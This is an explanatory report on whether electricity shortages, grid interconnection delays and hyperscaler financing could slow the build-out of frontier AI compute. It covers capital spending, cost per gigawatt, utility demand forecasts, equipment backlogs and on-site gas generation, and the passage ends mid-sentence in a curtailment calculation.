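# Can power shortages and the cost of borrowing slow frontier AI? Electricity, cash flow and debt in the AI building boom

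## How does money become computing power, and what could get in the way?

Modern AI models run on many thousands of specialised chips working together in one place. A developer needs the chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers using very large amounts of data, and again to run the finished model whenever a customer uses it. The industry calls this computing power *compute* and commonly measures it in H100s, after a chip from the American company Nvidia. Analysts convert other chips into the number of H100s that would do the same work. The chips sit in data centres, which are halls full of computer racks with heavy cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity.

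Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Many of them rent compute from hyperscalers, the few companies that own computing facilities on the largest scale: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Some analysts also include SpaceX. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

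Two things might hold the boom back. Power companies may be unable to supply electricity to new sites as fast as builders want it. And several hyperscalers now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, so they rely increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who can demand better terms or refuse to provide more money.

### From a lab's promise to a working chip

Building computing power usually starts with a promise to pay. In November 2025 Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was then under $9 billion, so it could not have paid from sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where the money came from instead.

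Anthropic agreed to lease a large batch of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years from a company that exists only to buy them and lease them to Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to that company, and the chip designer Broadcom promised to absorb part of any loss on most of that amount. Broadcom (2026) put the order at more than one gigawatt of electricity demand; a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive.

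The chips also need buildings to run in. At five sites, separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data halls for Fluidstack, a cloud computing company that rents the space and supplies it to Anthropic. At each site, a developer contributes land with a large power connection, permits, and a construction team already at work, which money alone cannot buy quickly. Fluidstack starts paying rent as the developer hands over finished capacity, and that rent repays the lenders. Money invested in 2026 therefore reaches a chip supplier or building contractor within months, but investors get it back over five or ten years.

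Hyperscalers have a shorter chain. Amazon buys chips, builds data centers and rents out the computing power through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose customers include OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta also train their own frontier models. In either arrangement, companies spend nearly all the money before they receive any rent or sales revenue, and they receive none until the site has power.

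### What the companies spend, and what they have left

Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Some of these last much longer than others. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking gear, which the company expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years.

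Large companies tell investors roughly how much capex to expect, a forecast known as guidance. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026), an investor who follows these figures on his blog, added up the latest guidance from the four biggest spenders and got $720–740 billion for 2026.

| Capital spending, $ billion | Guidance for all of 2026 | July–September 2026 | July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
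| Amazon | 220 | 78.7 | 36.1 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | 24.0 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | 34.9 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Together | 720–740 | 210.2 | 114.4 |

The 2025 figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates, and Microsoft's comes from Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. The jump is just as steep over whole years. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. In October 2025, Quartz reported that Alphabet forecast spending of $91–93 billion for that year.

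The companies count their spending differently. Meta includes repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash, but its quarterly figures in the table include finance leases, so their sum is not directly comparable with the forecast.

The four companies also revise their spending guidance. Their combined forecast rose from a little over $640 billion in January 2026 to $720–745 billion in July. Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars that year.

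Whether a company can pay for this itself depends on two further numbers. Operating cash flow is the cash its ordinary business brings in before any investment, and free cash flow is what remains after cash capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet had operating cash flow of $42.3 billion and capital spending of $51.4 billion, which left free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, so it must have spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives.

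A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter just described. Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years the company uses it, so only part of that cost reduces this quarter's profit, but the company has to pay the supplier now. It covers the gap by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

### Power, energy and the price of a gigawatt

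A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 homes, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*. Energy is power multiplied by time, and for large users it is measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh).

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a microwave oven that draws 1,000 watts uses about 2.8 watt-hours in ten seconds. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A data centre drawing one gigawatt uses one gigawatt-hour every hour, enough for about 1.7 billion such replies.

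A grid needs enough energy over the year and enough power at every moment. It may have plenty of energy for the year and still lack the power to serve a big new customer on the hottest afternoon in July.

The Anthropic deals allow a rough estimate of the price of one gigawatt of AI computing. The five building projects borrowed $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. If the $34.5 billion of chip loans equals the price of the chips and buys exactly one gigawatt of them, chips and buildings together cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt.

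If the chips run at full power all year, cooling uses no electricity, and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, one gigawatt for 8,760 hours is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) and costs about $0.7 billion a year, or $58 million a month. The $34.5 billion for the chips, spread evenly over the 60-month lease, is $575 million a month. One month of idle chips therefore costs about as much as ten months of electricity.

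These assumptions are crude, but the errors are small compared with a ratio of ten to one. Debt is an imperfect measure of cost. Anthropic's order was for more than one gigawatt, so $34.5 billion is somewhat too high as a price per gigawatt. Developers normally put some of their own money into a building, so $10.6 billion is probably too low. Epoch AI's separate estimate for a typical site is consistent with both corrections, at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt of server power. Its total of $44 billion is close to the $45.1 billion from the debt figures. Individual sites vary more, with borrowing ranging from about $7.7 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to about $13.3 billion at River Bend and Meridian Arc, though some of that spread may reflect how much each developer chose to borrow.

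The electricity figure is, if anything, slightly high. In a model of a one-gigawatt hyperscaler site with Nvidia servers, Epoch AI assumed that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other losses add 14% to electricity use, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour ($83.40 per megawatt-hour). On those assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year, which costs $0.6 billion. That is some 7% of the site's total annual cost of about $8.5 billion. The total rises to about $13 billion if the hardware stays useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, but electricity stays below a tenth of the total in both cases.

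Dividing the chips' price by 60 also ignores interest. Epoch AI counted 24 cents a year for every dollar of servers, to cover wear and investors' expected return. At that rate, the $34.5 billion costs $690 million a month, so an idle month costs as much as a year of electricity.

A developer might have to choose between power now at $160 per megawatt-hour and a wait for grid power at $80. Paying double for the full five years costs an extra $3.5 billion. Leaving the chips idle for six months costs almost the same, before counting lost income from customers. If the wait is longer than about six months, the expensive power is cheaper overall, which helps explain why builders care far more about when electricity arrives than about its price.

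The comparison holds only for chips already bought. A builder who sees a delay coming can postpone the order or send the chips to another site, and Anthropic's lenders protect themselves in a similar way by paying out only as racks arrive. The builder then loses sales and time against competitors, which is harder to price and may well be worse.

### Two possible brakes

A shortage of power could therefore stop a project even if its power bill is a minor expense. A site without a connection earns nothing, however much its owner would pay per megawatt-hour. The obstacle might be the grid operator's queue, a missing transformer, too few power plants, or neighbours who object.

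Money works differently, because the builder can nearly always get some at a price. On $45 billion of debt, an extra percentage point of interest costs $450 million a year, and a rise of about 1.6 points costs as much as all the electricity. Higher interest rates gradually eliminate the least promising projects. Building stops more abruptly only if lenders refuse to lend on any terms or shareholders press executives to spend less.

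People who argue about limits on power and financing often confuse three questions: whether a limit exists, whether it slows spending, and whether it holds back frontier compute. Grid connections may take years, and companies may have run through their own cash, with little effect on spending, because builders can put generators on their own land and a young company can borrow with a richer partner's backing. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That conclusion is based on one lab with two wealthy suppliers behind it, and it predates the October results in which Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion.

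Lower spending can also be misread as a sign of nervous investors. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributed the cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion for the quarter.

The totals in the table do not show whether slower spending would slow frontier AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, and much of what AWS builds serves ordinary business customers. A company that had to cut $20 billion could reduce spending on any of these before it cut the chips used to train its most capable models or those of the labs that rent from it.

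## How much electricity do AI data centres need?

Data centres of every kind, from bank computer rooms to AI training sites, used about 176 TWh of electricity in the United States in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) takes this estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. The laboratory counts the servers that manufacturers ship, works out how much power each type draws, and adds cooling and other losses. In December 2024 it projected that the share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

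In the laboratory's newer edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. These percentages are higher than the previous edition's mostly because they are for a later year, since the new central figure for 2028 falls in the middle of the old range.

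Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. The IEA found that use at AI-focused sites rose by 50%, and it expects all data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand.

Epoch AI estimated the power that AI alone requires by counting the chips sold by the largest manufacturers and multiplying each chip's maximum rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The total at the end of 2025 was about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Running every chip at full power all year would use 263 TWh, more than half of the IEA's figure for all data centres. Actual use must be well below that, because chips are partly idle much of the time and buyers had probably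 not yet installed some of those sold late in the year.

### How fast the biggest sites are growing

Developers train a model on chips that constantly exchange results, which is easiest when the chips are on one site. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. In November 2026 the largest was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

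These figures exclude cooling, for which Epoch AI typically adds 20% at a hyperscaler's site. Including cooling brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW at its peak. Epoch AI infers many of the figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and estimates that about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

If the ten-month doubling continued, the largest site would reach about 3,600 MW by the spring of 2028. The biggest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is due to reach only 2,263 MW by then. Known plans therefore imply slower growth than the trend, but a new project could overtake Fairwater, since some developers have gone from empty land to a working site in under two years.

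### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Suppose the owner of a 500 MW site wants four times as much compute. With chips as efficient as the old ones, the site would need 2,000 MW. But Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, so chips one year newer do about 1.4 times as much calculation per unit of electricity. If the owner refits the whole site with these chips, it needs about 1,430 MW (2,000 ÷ 1.4).

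But owners rarely throw away year-old chips. If the owner keeps the original equipment and buys new chips only for the extra compute, the site needs about 1,570 MW. If the fourfold increase takes two years instead of one, efficiency roughly doubles in that time, and a complete refit needs only about twice the original power.

The largest sites fit this arithmetic closely. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43, almost exactly the yearly gain in chip efficiency.

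An owner who could get no extra electricity could still add compute by replacing old chips. Replacing the oldest fifth of the equipment every year would eventually raise compute by about 40% a year on the same power supply. A hard limit on electricity would therefore slow the growth of compute from 3.3 times a year to 1.4 times.

A developer can also reduce the power it needs by taking longer over each training run. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, compares the training of xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, with that of OpenAI's GPT-4 two years earlier. Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute, but its cluster drew only about seven times as much power (150 MW against 22 MW) because the chips were better and the run was longer.

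Training runs now last more than 100 days, and labs racing to release models will not want to make them much longer. EPRI and Epoch AI therefore expect the power demand of the largest runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year, reaching 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They did not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

Efficiency gains have not reduced total electricity use, because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a job autonomously can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

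### Why forecasts for 2030 disagree

US utilities file demand forecasts with the federal energy regulator. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up these forecasts. In 2022 utilities expected summer peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025 they expected growth of 166 GW, about 90 GW of it from data centres.

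Utilities' demand estimates start from customers' connection requests, and developers request far more than they will ever build. In August 2026 the governor of Texas cited more than 474 GW of requests, about 90% of them from data centres, according to an article by the retailer Shipley Energy on Boston 25 News. The total is more than five times the state's record peak demand. The data centre requests, about 427 GW, exceed half of peak summer demand in the United States.

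Many of these requests are duplicates. A developer who wants power quickly may ask several utilities to connect the same project and then build where the first one agrees, so the national total includes the project several times. Other requests are speculative, from applicants who have land but no tenant or financing.

Some utilities deal with this by counting only customers who have committed money. American Electric Power, which serves several states, had 190 GW of requests in its queue, five times the size of its existing system. Based on signed agreements, it forecast 24 GW of new demand by 2030 (S&P Global, 2025).

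Others estimate how much of each request will turn into actual demand. Georgia Power, for example, allows for customers who choose another utility, abandon their project or use less power than they asked for. Forecasters also have to estimate when a site will open and how quickly its owner will fill it with servers. Much of this is judgement because many of these new kinds of facility lack historical data, as Wilson and Meyer (2025) point out in *Forecasting for Large Loads*.

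Small differences in judgement can greatly change a demand forecast because the assumptions are multiplied together. For 10 GW of requests, one forecaster might assume that developers complete 40% of the projects, that the finished sites need 70% of the power requested, and that they reach 60% of that level by 2030. This gives demand of about 1.7 GW. Assuming 60%, 80% and 80% instead gives 3.8 GW, more than twice as much.

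Wilson and colleagues think that utilities have overestimated data centre growth by about 25 GW. They compared the utilities' forecast of 90 GW with a projection of 65 GW that the investment bank TD Cowen based on expected chip shipments. Counting chips avoids the duplication that arises when a developer asks several utilities for power for the same project. However, TD Cowen made its projection in mid-2024, before much of the recent rise in spending. Utilities have also underestimated growth in the past. In 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but the later figure was 25 GW.

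The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expects slower growth at first than utilities do. It forecasts that total electricity use will grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Utilities expect use to rise from 4,335 TWh in 2025 to 5,591 TWh in 2030. For both forecasts to be right, use would have to grow by about 7.5% a year from 2028 to 2030.

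Even forecasters who base their estimates on equipment disagree. For American data centres in 2030, the Berkeley team (Smith and colleagues) estimates 649 TWh in its central case, while the IEA estimated about 430 TWh in early 2025. The gap equals a constant 25 GW of demand. The Berkeley team attributes it to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship. Some of the team's assumptions push its estimate up. For lack of better data, it assumes that every custom AI chip in the world goes to an American site, though Google runs some of its chips abroad. Cutting all AI chip shipments by 15% lowers the team's estimate to 578 TWh, which closes only a third of the gap.

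The Berkeley figure for the United States also doesn't account for shortages of grid power, so it is the electricity the chips would use if all of them arrived and could be connected. The IEA, by contrast, kept its world projection close to the 2025 version despite booming investment, because it thinks shortages of energy equipment and chips make faster growth less likely. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, data centres outside the United States would use only about 20% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025.

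Estimates also differ because they assume different prices for computing capacity. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates power demand from investment. It projects that if spending on generative AI keeps growing at its recent pace through 2030, it will total $2.35 trillion and add about 84 GW to American demand, or $28 billion per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the same money would pay for only about 53 GW. If the industry keeps spending at the rate planned for 2026, it may also reach $2.35 trillion well before 2030.

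Energy forecasts are also difficult to convert into grid capacity. The Berkeley team's forecast of 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW. But data centres typically use only about half of the connection capacity they ask for, because they keep spare equipment and leave room for maintenance. Smith and colleagues therefore estimate that the data centres would need 148 GW of connections, so the same forecast can be reported as either 74 GW or 148 GW.

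### National totals and local clusters

Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they cluster in a few places, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The biggest American cluster is in Northern Virginia, outside Washington. S&P Global reported a forecast that Virginia's data centres would need about 12.1 GW from the grid in 2025. That is about 8% of summer peak demand on the grid run by PJM, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM uses demand forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to pay for years ahead.

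The utilities' forecasts, which cover all their customers, differ just as widely from place to place:

| Area | Expected growth in summer peak, 2025–2030 (GW) | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 53.2 | 62 |
| Georgia Power | 8.0 | 45 |
| SPP (central plains) | 24.2 | 42 |
| PJM | 29.7 | 19 |
| Florida Power & Light | 1.6 | 6 |
| United States | 166.0 | 20 |

In Texas, about 18 GW of the expected growth, a third of the total, comes from factories, hydrogen plants and the oil and gas industry rather than data centres.

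A single site can also use a large share of one utility's power. When xAI's first training cluster in Memphis drew about 150 MW, that was 5% of the local utility's peak demand, according to EPRI. One gigawatt would have been about a third. Power is already scarce in established data centre markets, including Northern Virginia, Silicon Valley, Dallas, Phoenix and Chicago. Wilson and colleagues found developers looking for it in regions that have never had large data centres.

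## Why does connecting a data centre to the grid take years, and can builders avoid the wait?

A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts can overload nearby power lines and transformers, which can cut off other customers. The utility or grid operator therefore simulates the network with the new site attached before connecting it. If the simulation shows an overload, the site has to wait until the utility installs bigger equipment. This sequence of studies, contracts and construction is called interconnection.

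New power plants and large electricity users both go through interconnection, the plants to supply the grid and the users to draw from it. The two groups wait in separate queues, and most published statistics cover the power plants.

### From request to connection

A power plant's developer files a request to connect to the grid and joins a queue that is usually first-come, first-served. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), in the magazine Works in Progress, describes the stages that follow. In the system impact study, the operator models the grid at peak demand, when lines and transformers carry the most power, and estimates the cost of any upgrades the plant needs. The developer then decides whether to pay or withdraw. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.

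Developers who continue receive a second study and a second quote, this time for the physical link between the plant and the grid. Those who accept the quote sign an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building only after that. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34.2 months.

When a developer drops out of the queue, the projects behind it can be delayed. Suppose the first plant in the queue needs a new transformer. The grid operator adds that transformer to the model it uses for later applicants, so the second plant looks cheap to connect. If the first developer then withdraws, nobody builds the transformer, and the operator has to study the second plant again. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating. Many operators now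 study projects in groups and divide the costs among them, which makes a single withdrawal less disruptive.

Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000, partly because many were speculative or duplicated others. The median wait for a power plant to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median at 60 months in 2025.

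*Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues, reports a median wait of 5.5 years for plants that started operating in 2025 and 4.8 years for those that started in the first half of 2026. Projects that withdrew in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025, so weak projects seem to be leaving sooner. The 4.8-year median is a poor guide to how long a new applicant will wait, because it covers plants whose developers typically applied around 2021 and leaves out projects that withdrew.

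Data centres follow a similar path with their local utility. At Duke Energy in North Carolina, a large customer goes through a transmission study, may negotiate a letter agreement, and then signs a supply contract, according to *Developments on How Duke Energy Integrates Data Centers*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins. Duke Energy studies these customers in groups too.

The figures for large users mostly describe the worst delays, not typical ones. Some utilities have reported waits of up to 7 to 10 years, according to *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). In Northern Virginia the wait can reach 7 years, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. American Electric Power's Ohio utility refused all new data centre agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied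 the effects of 30 GW of expected demand.

A signed agreement does not guarantee the date either. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), describes utilities that promise a site 500 MW in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they cannot get the equipment. Utilities often give developers a "will-serve letter", a written commitment to supply power. Allison Clements, who has served on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), told a 2025 conference that such letters "don't mean anything anymore" (Latitude Media, 2025).

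### Enough energy, but not at the peak

Works in Progress argues that America already has enough electricity for its data centres and that the hard part is getting it to them. The country does have enough for most hours of the year. Norris and colleagues found that average demand on the 22 large grids they studied was only 53% of peak demand. A grid built for a peak of 100 GW would therefore serve about 53 GW on average, leaving many of its plants and lines with spare capacity.

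The spare capacity disappears on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. Data centres need power then too, and planners normally assume that a new one will draw its full load. The think tank CSIS concluded in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) that the United States had effectively no spare capacity at the peak.

CSIS reached this conclusion by counting only the capacity that power plants can be relied on to provide when demand is highest. The country's total capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the new capacity was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. When PJM plans for its peak, it counts a coal plant at 84% of its full capacity, a gas plant at 78% and a solar farm at 13%. CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country and found that the capacity available at the peak had stagnated since 2010 and might have fallen.

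Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues similarly estimate that, after allowing for required reserves, the grid has almost no spare capacity at peak demand in 2026 and will have a shortfall by 2027. They expect American data centres to add 21 GW of demand in 2026, while the grid gains about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all its customers.

Connecting power plants faster would therefore help less than the size of the queue suggests. Plants with a combined capacity of 1,919 GW were waiting in mid-2026, but 682 GW of that was solar, which at PJM's rating would count for less than 90 GW at the peak. The queue also held 305 GW of gas plants, which count for much more at the peak, but their developers need turbines.

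### Waiting for equipment

Utilities and power companies have to order transformers, circuit breakers and turbines from manufacturers with long backlogs. The figures below come from Norris and colleagues (transformers and circuit breakers), Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* (turbines), and *The Rise of AI* (transmission and nuclear power), a report by the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours natural gas.

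| Equipment | Time to get or build it | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–5 years (under 1 year in 2020) | mid-2024 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | about 3 years | late 2023 |
| Gas turbines, US delivery | about 6 years on average | autumn 2026 |
| Transmission to reach large solar and wind farms | 5–10 years | 2025 |
| New nuclear plants | 5–10 years | 2025 |

The transformer and circuit breaker figures are old, so the waits may have changed. A utility can order a transformer while it plans a line, so many of these waits overlap and the connection date depends on the slowest one. For a site that needs a long new line, the line usually takes longest. The National Center for Energy Analytics sees no clear way to build transmission much faster.

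Gas turbines used to be a quicker way to get power. CSIS noted that a gas plant can take as little as a year to build. But global turbine orders have passed 100 GW, while factories have an estimated capacity of 60 to 70 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. A utility that orders a large turbine today may not receive it until 2031 or later.

### Building a gas plant on site

Many builders respond by generating power on their own side of the utility's meter, known as behind-the-meter generation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the approach famous in Memphis in 2024. Its new data centre could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Thomas reports that mobile generators began arriving in June and powered the first group of chips by early September, about four months after work on the site started. xAI planned to keep the generators only as emergency backup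 after the utility upgraded the connection. By mid-2026, however, its two sites near Memphis had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running.

Builders avoid the wait for large turbines by buying smaller machines. Some use truck-mounted generators, turbines based on jet engines, piston engines, or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Crusoe, which is developing OpenAI's site in Abilene, bought 29 jet-derived turbines totalling 986 MW. It then ordered 1.21 GW more from Boom Supersonic, which is developing passenger jets and had never sold power equipment. For its El Paso data centre, Meta arranged for a supplier to install 813 small generators, which will run separately from the grid for their first five years.

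In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $3.4 billion on 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators, including engineering and construction. That is $2 billion per gigawatt, less than a twentieth of the roughly $45 billion that chips and buildings cost per gigawatt. The supplier OnePWR had ordered the generators about two years earlier but could not finance them, so Anthropic in effect bought OnePWR's place in the queue. National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze* reports that Anthropic expects delivery within two years.

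The generators' price is small compared with the income from an AI data centre, which Thomas puts at $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At $11 million, a gigawatt earns $11 billion a year, so the generators pay for themselves if they bring it into use ten weeks early. This leaves out fuel, maintenance and the cost of running the data centre, but even a much lower income would justify buying the generators if the alternative were a delay of several years.

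Most of this capacity is still only planned, and it is unclear how much developers will build. In mid-2026 Thomas counted about 90 GW of planned on-site capacity at 59 data centres. Only 2 GW was running, and xAI owned three-quarters of it. By October developers had announced more than 100 gas plants totalling over 115 GW, of which 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

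The 15.8 GW construction figure may be too high. Cleanview's October update, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports a roughly fourfold increase since June. Thomas counted 1.1 GW of power equipment in June, so the October total would be less than 5 GW. He also counted 7.8 GW at sites where the data centre was under construction but the generators had not always arrived, and the 15.8 GW may be based on that looser definition.

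Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted an even larger 189 GW of gas capacity in development to power American data centres directly. But historically, only about 30% of proposed American gas projects have reached operation, according to a figure from Thomas in Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. At that rate, about 35 GW of the 115 GW would reach operation.

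On-site plants can be delayed too. Thomas describes a Stargate project in New Mexico that depends on a gas pipeline the state blocked, and a New Jersey site where a Microsoft supplier has struggled to get an air permit for its 400 MW plant. He expected between 5 and 13 GW of on-site capacity to be running by the end of 2027. The October figure of 4.9 GW was already close to the bottom of that range more than a year early, which suggests that his lowest estimate was too cautious.

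The smaller machines also waste more fuel. Few of the planned plants will use the combined-cycle design, which generates extra electricity from waste heat, so they will probably emit more carbon dioxide than other gas plants. Some owners intend to switch to the grid when they get a connection. Musfika Mishi of the consultancy BloombergNEF warned that the plants could keep fossil fuels in use for much longer.

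### Solar power, batteries and old reactors

Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build than most alternatives. In Texas, maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW over a similar period. Under a rule operators call "connect and manage", Texas connects new power plants before it has finished every grid upgrade, on condition that they reduce output when lines are full. Works in Progress credits much of the state's speed to this rule.

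Solar panels produce no power at night, but a data centre runs around the clock. PJM rates solar at 13% of its capacity, so a developer would need about 7.7 GW of panels to provide 1 GW that the grid could count on at the peak. Batteries help by moving solar power into the evening, and they smooth the sudden swings in power demand that AI training causes. In March 2026 Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global. But a 1 GW site needs 8 GWh of stored energy to run through an eight-hour shortage, and a shortage lasting several days would require a generator.

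Nuclear plants run day and night, and reopening an old one is faster than building a new one. But CSIS identified only three that owners could reopen: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which Microsoft is paying to bring back in 2028. Together they would supply about 2.2 GW, less than two sites the size of Amazon's New Carlisle campus would need. All other closed reactors are too far into dismantling to reopen. Upgrading reactors that are already running could add roughly 3 GW more.

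A builder can also put a data centre next to a working power plant and buy its output directly, which may avoid some of the wait for new lines. But if the plant was already supplying the grid, the grid's other customers lose that power at peak demand, and someone has to replace it. Norris and colleagues report that the industry does not regard this as a long-term solution for the whole system.

### Building where the grid has room

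Developers can look for a grid with more spare capacity, since a model can be trained far from its users. CSIS found that builders were planning very large data centres in Louisiana and Mississippi, two states that previously had almost none. A site still needs suitable local power lines, but developers who can choose among states can avoid the worst queues.

In practice, many developers stay in places where the grid is already crowded. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) compares the announced locations of data centres with the places where the existing grid could serve them most easily. It models 16 American regions to find where 49 GW of new data centre demand should go if the only aim were to reduce the need for power cuts.

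The model placed less than 4 GW in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but announcements suggest developers plan about 13 GW there. Developers also want fibre-optic cables, workers, land and water, which are often easier to find in established markets. A distant site may not suit customers who need fast responses.

### Agreeing to use less at the peak

The grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year, so a data centre could offer to use less power in those hours. The grid operator might then connect it without waiting for new power plants. Norris and colleagues tried to measure how much extra demand the existing grid could take on these terms.

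They collected data on hourly electricity demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They took each area's highest summer and winter demand in those nine years as the ceilings that planners were prepared to meet. They then added a constant block of new demand to every hour and counted whatever exceeded the ceiling as power the new users would have to give up.

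If D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new demand and P is the ceiling, the new users have to cut the larger of zero and D + L − P. The share of their energy they lose over a year is the sum of these cuts divided by 8,760 × L, the energy they would use at full power. With a ceiling of 100 GW, existing demand of 97 GW and 5 GW of new data centres, the data centres have to cut 2 GW. If existing demand reaches 100 GW, they have to cut all 5 GW.

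The researchers then solved for the largest L that kept the average annual loss to a chosen share:

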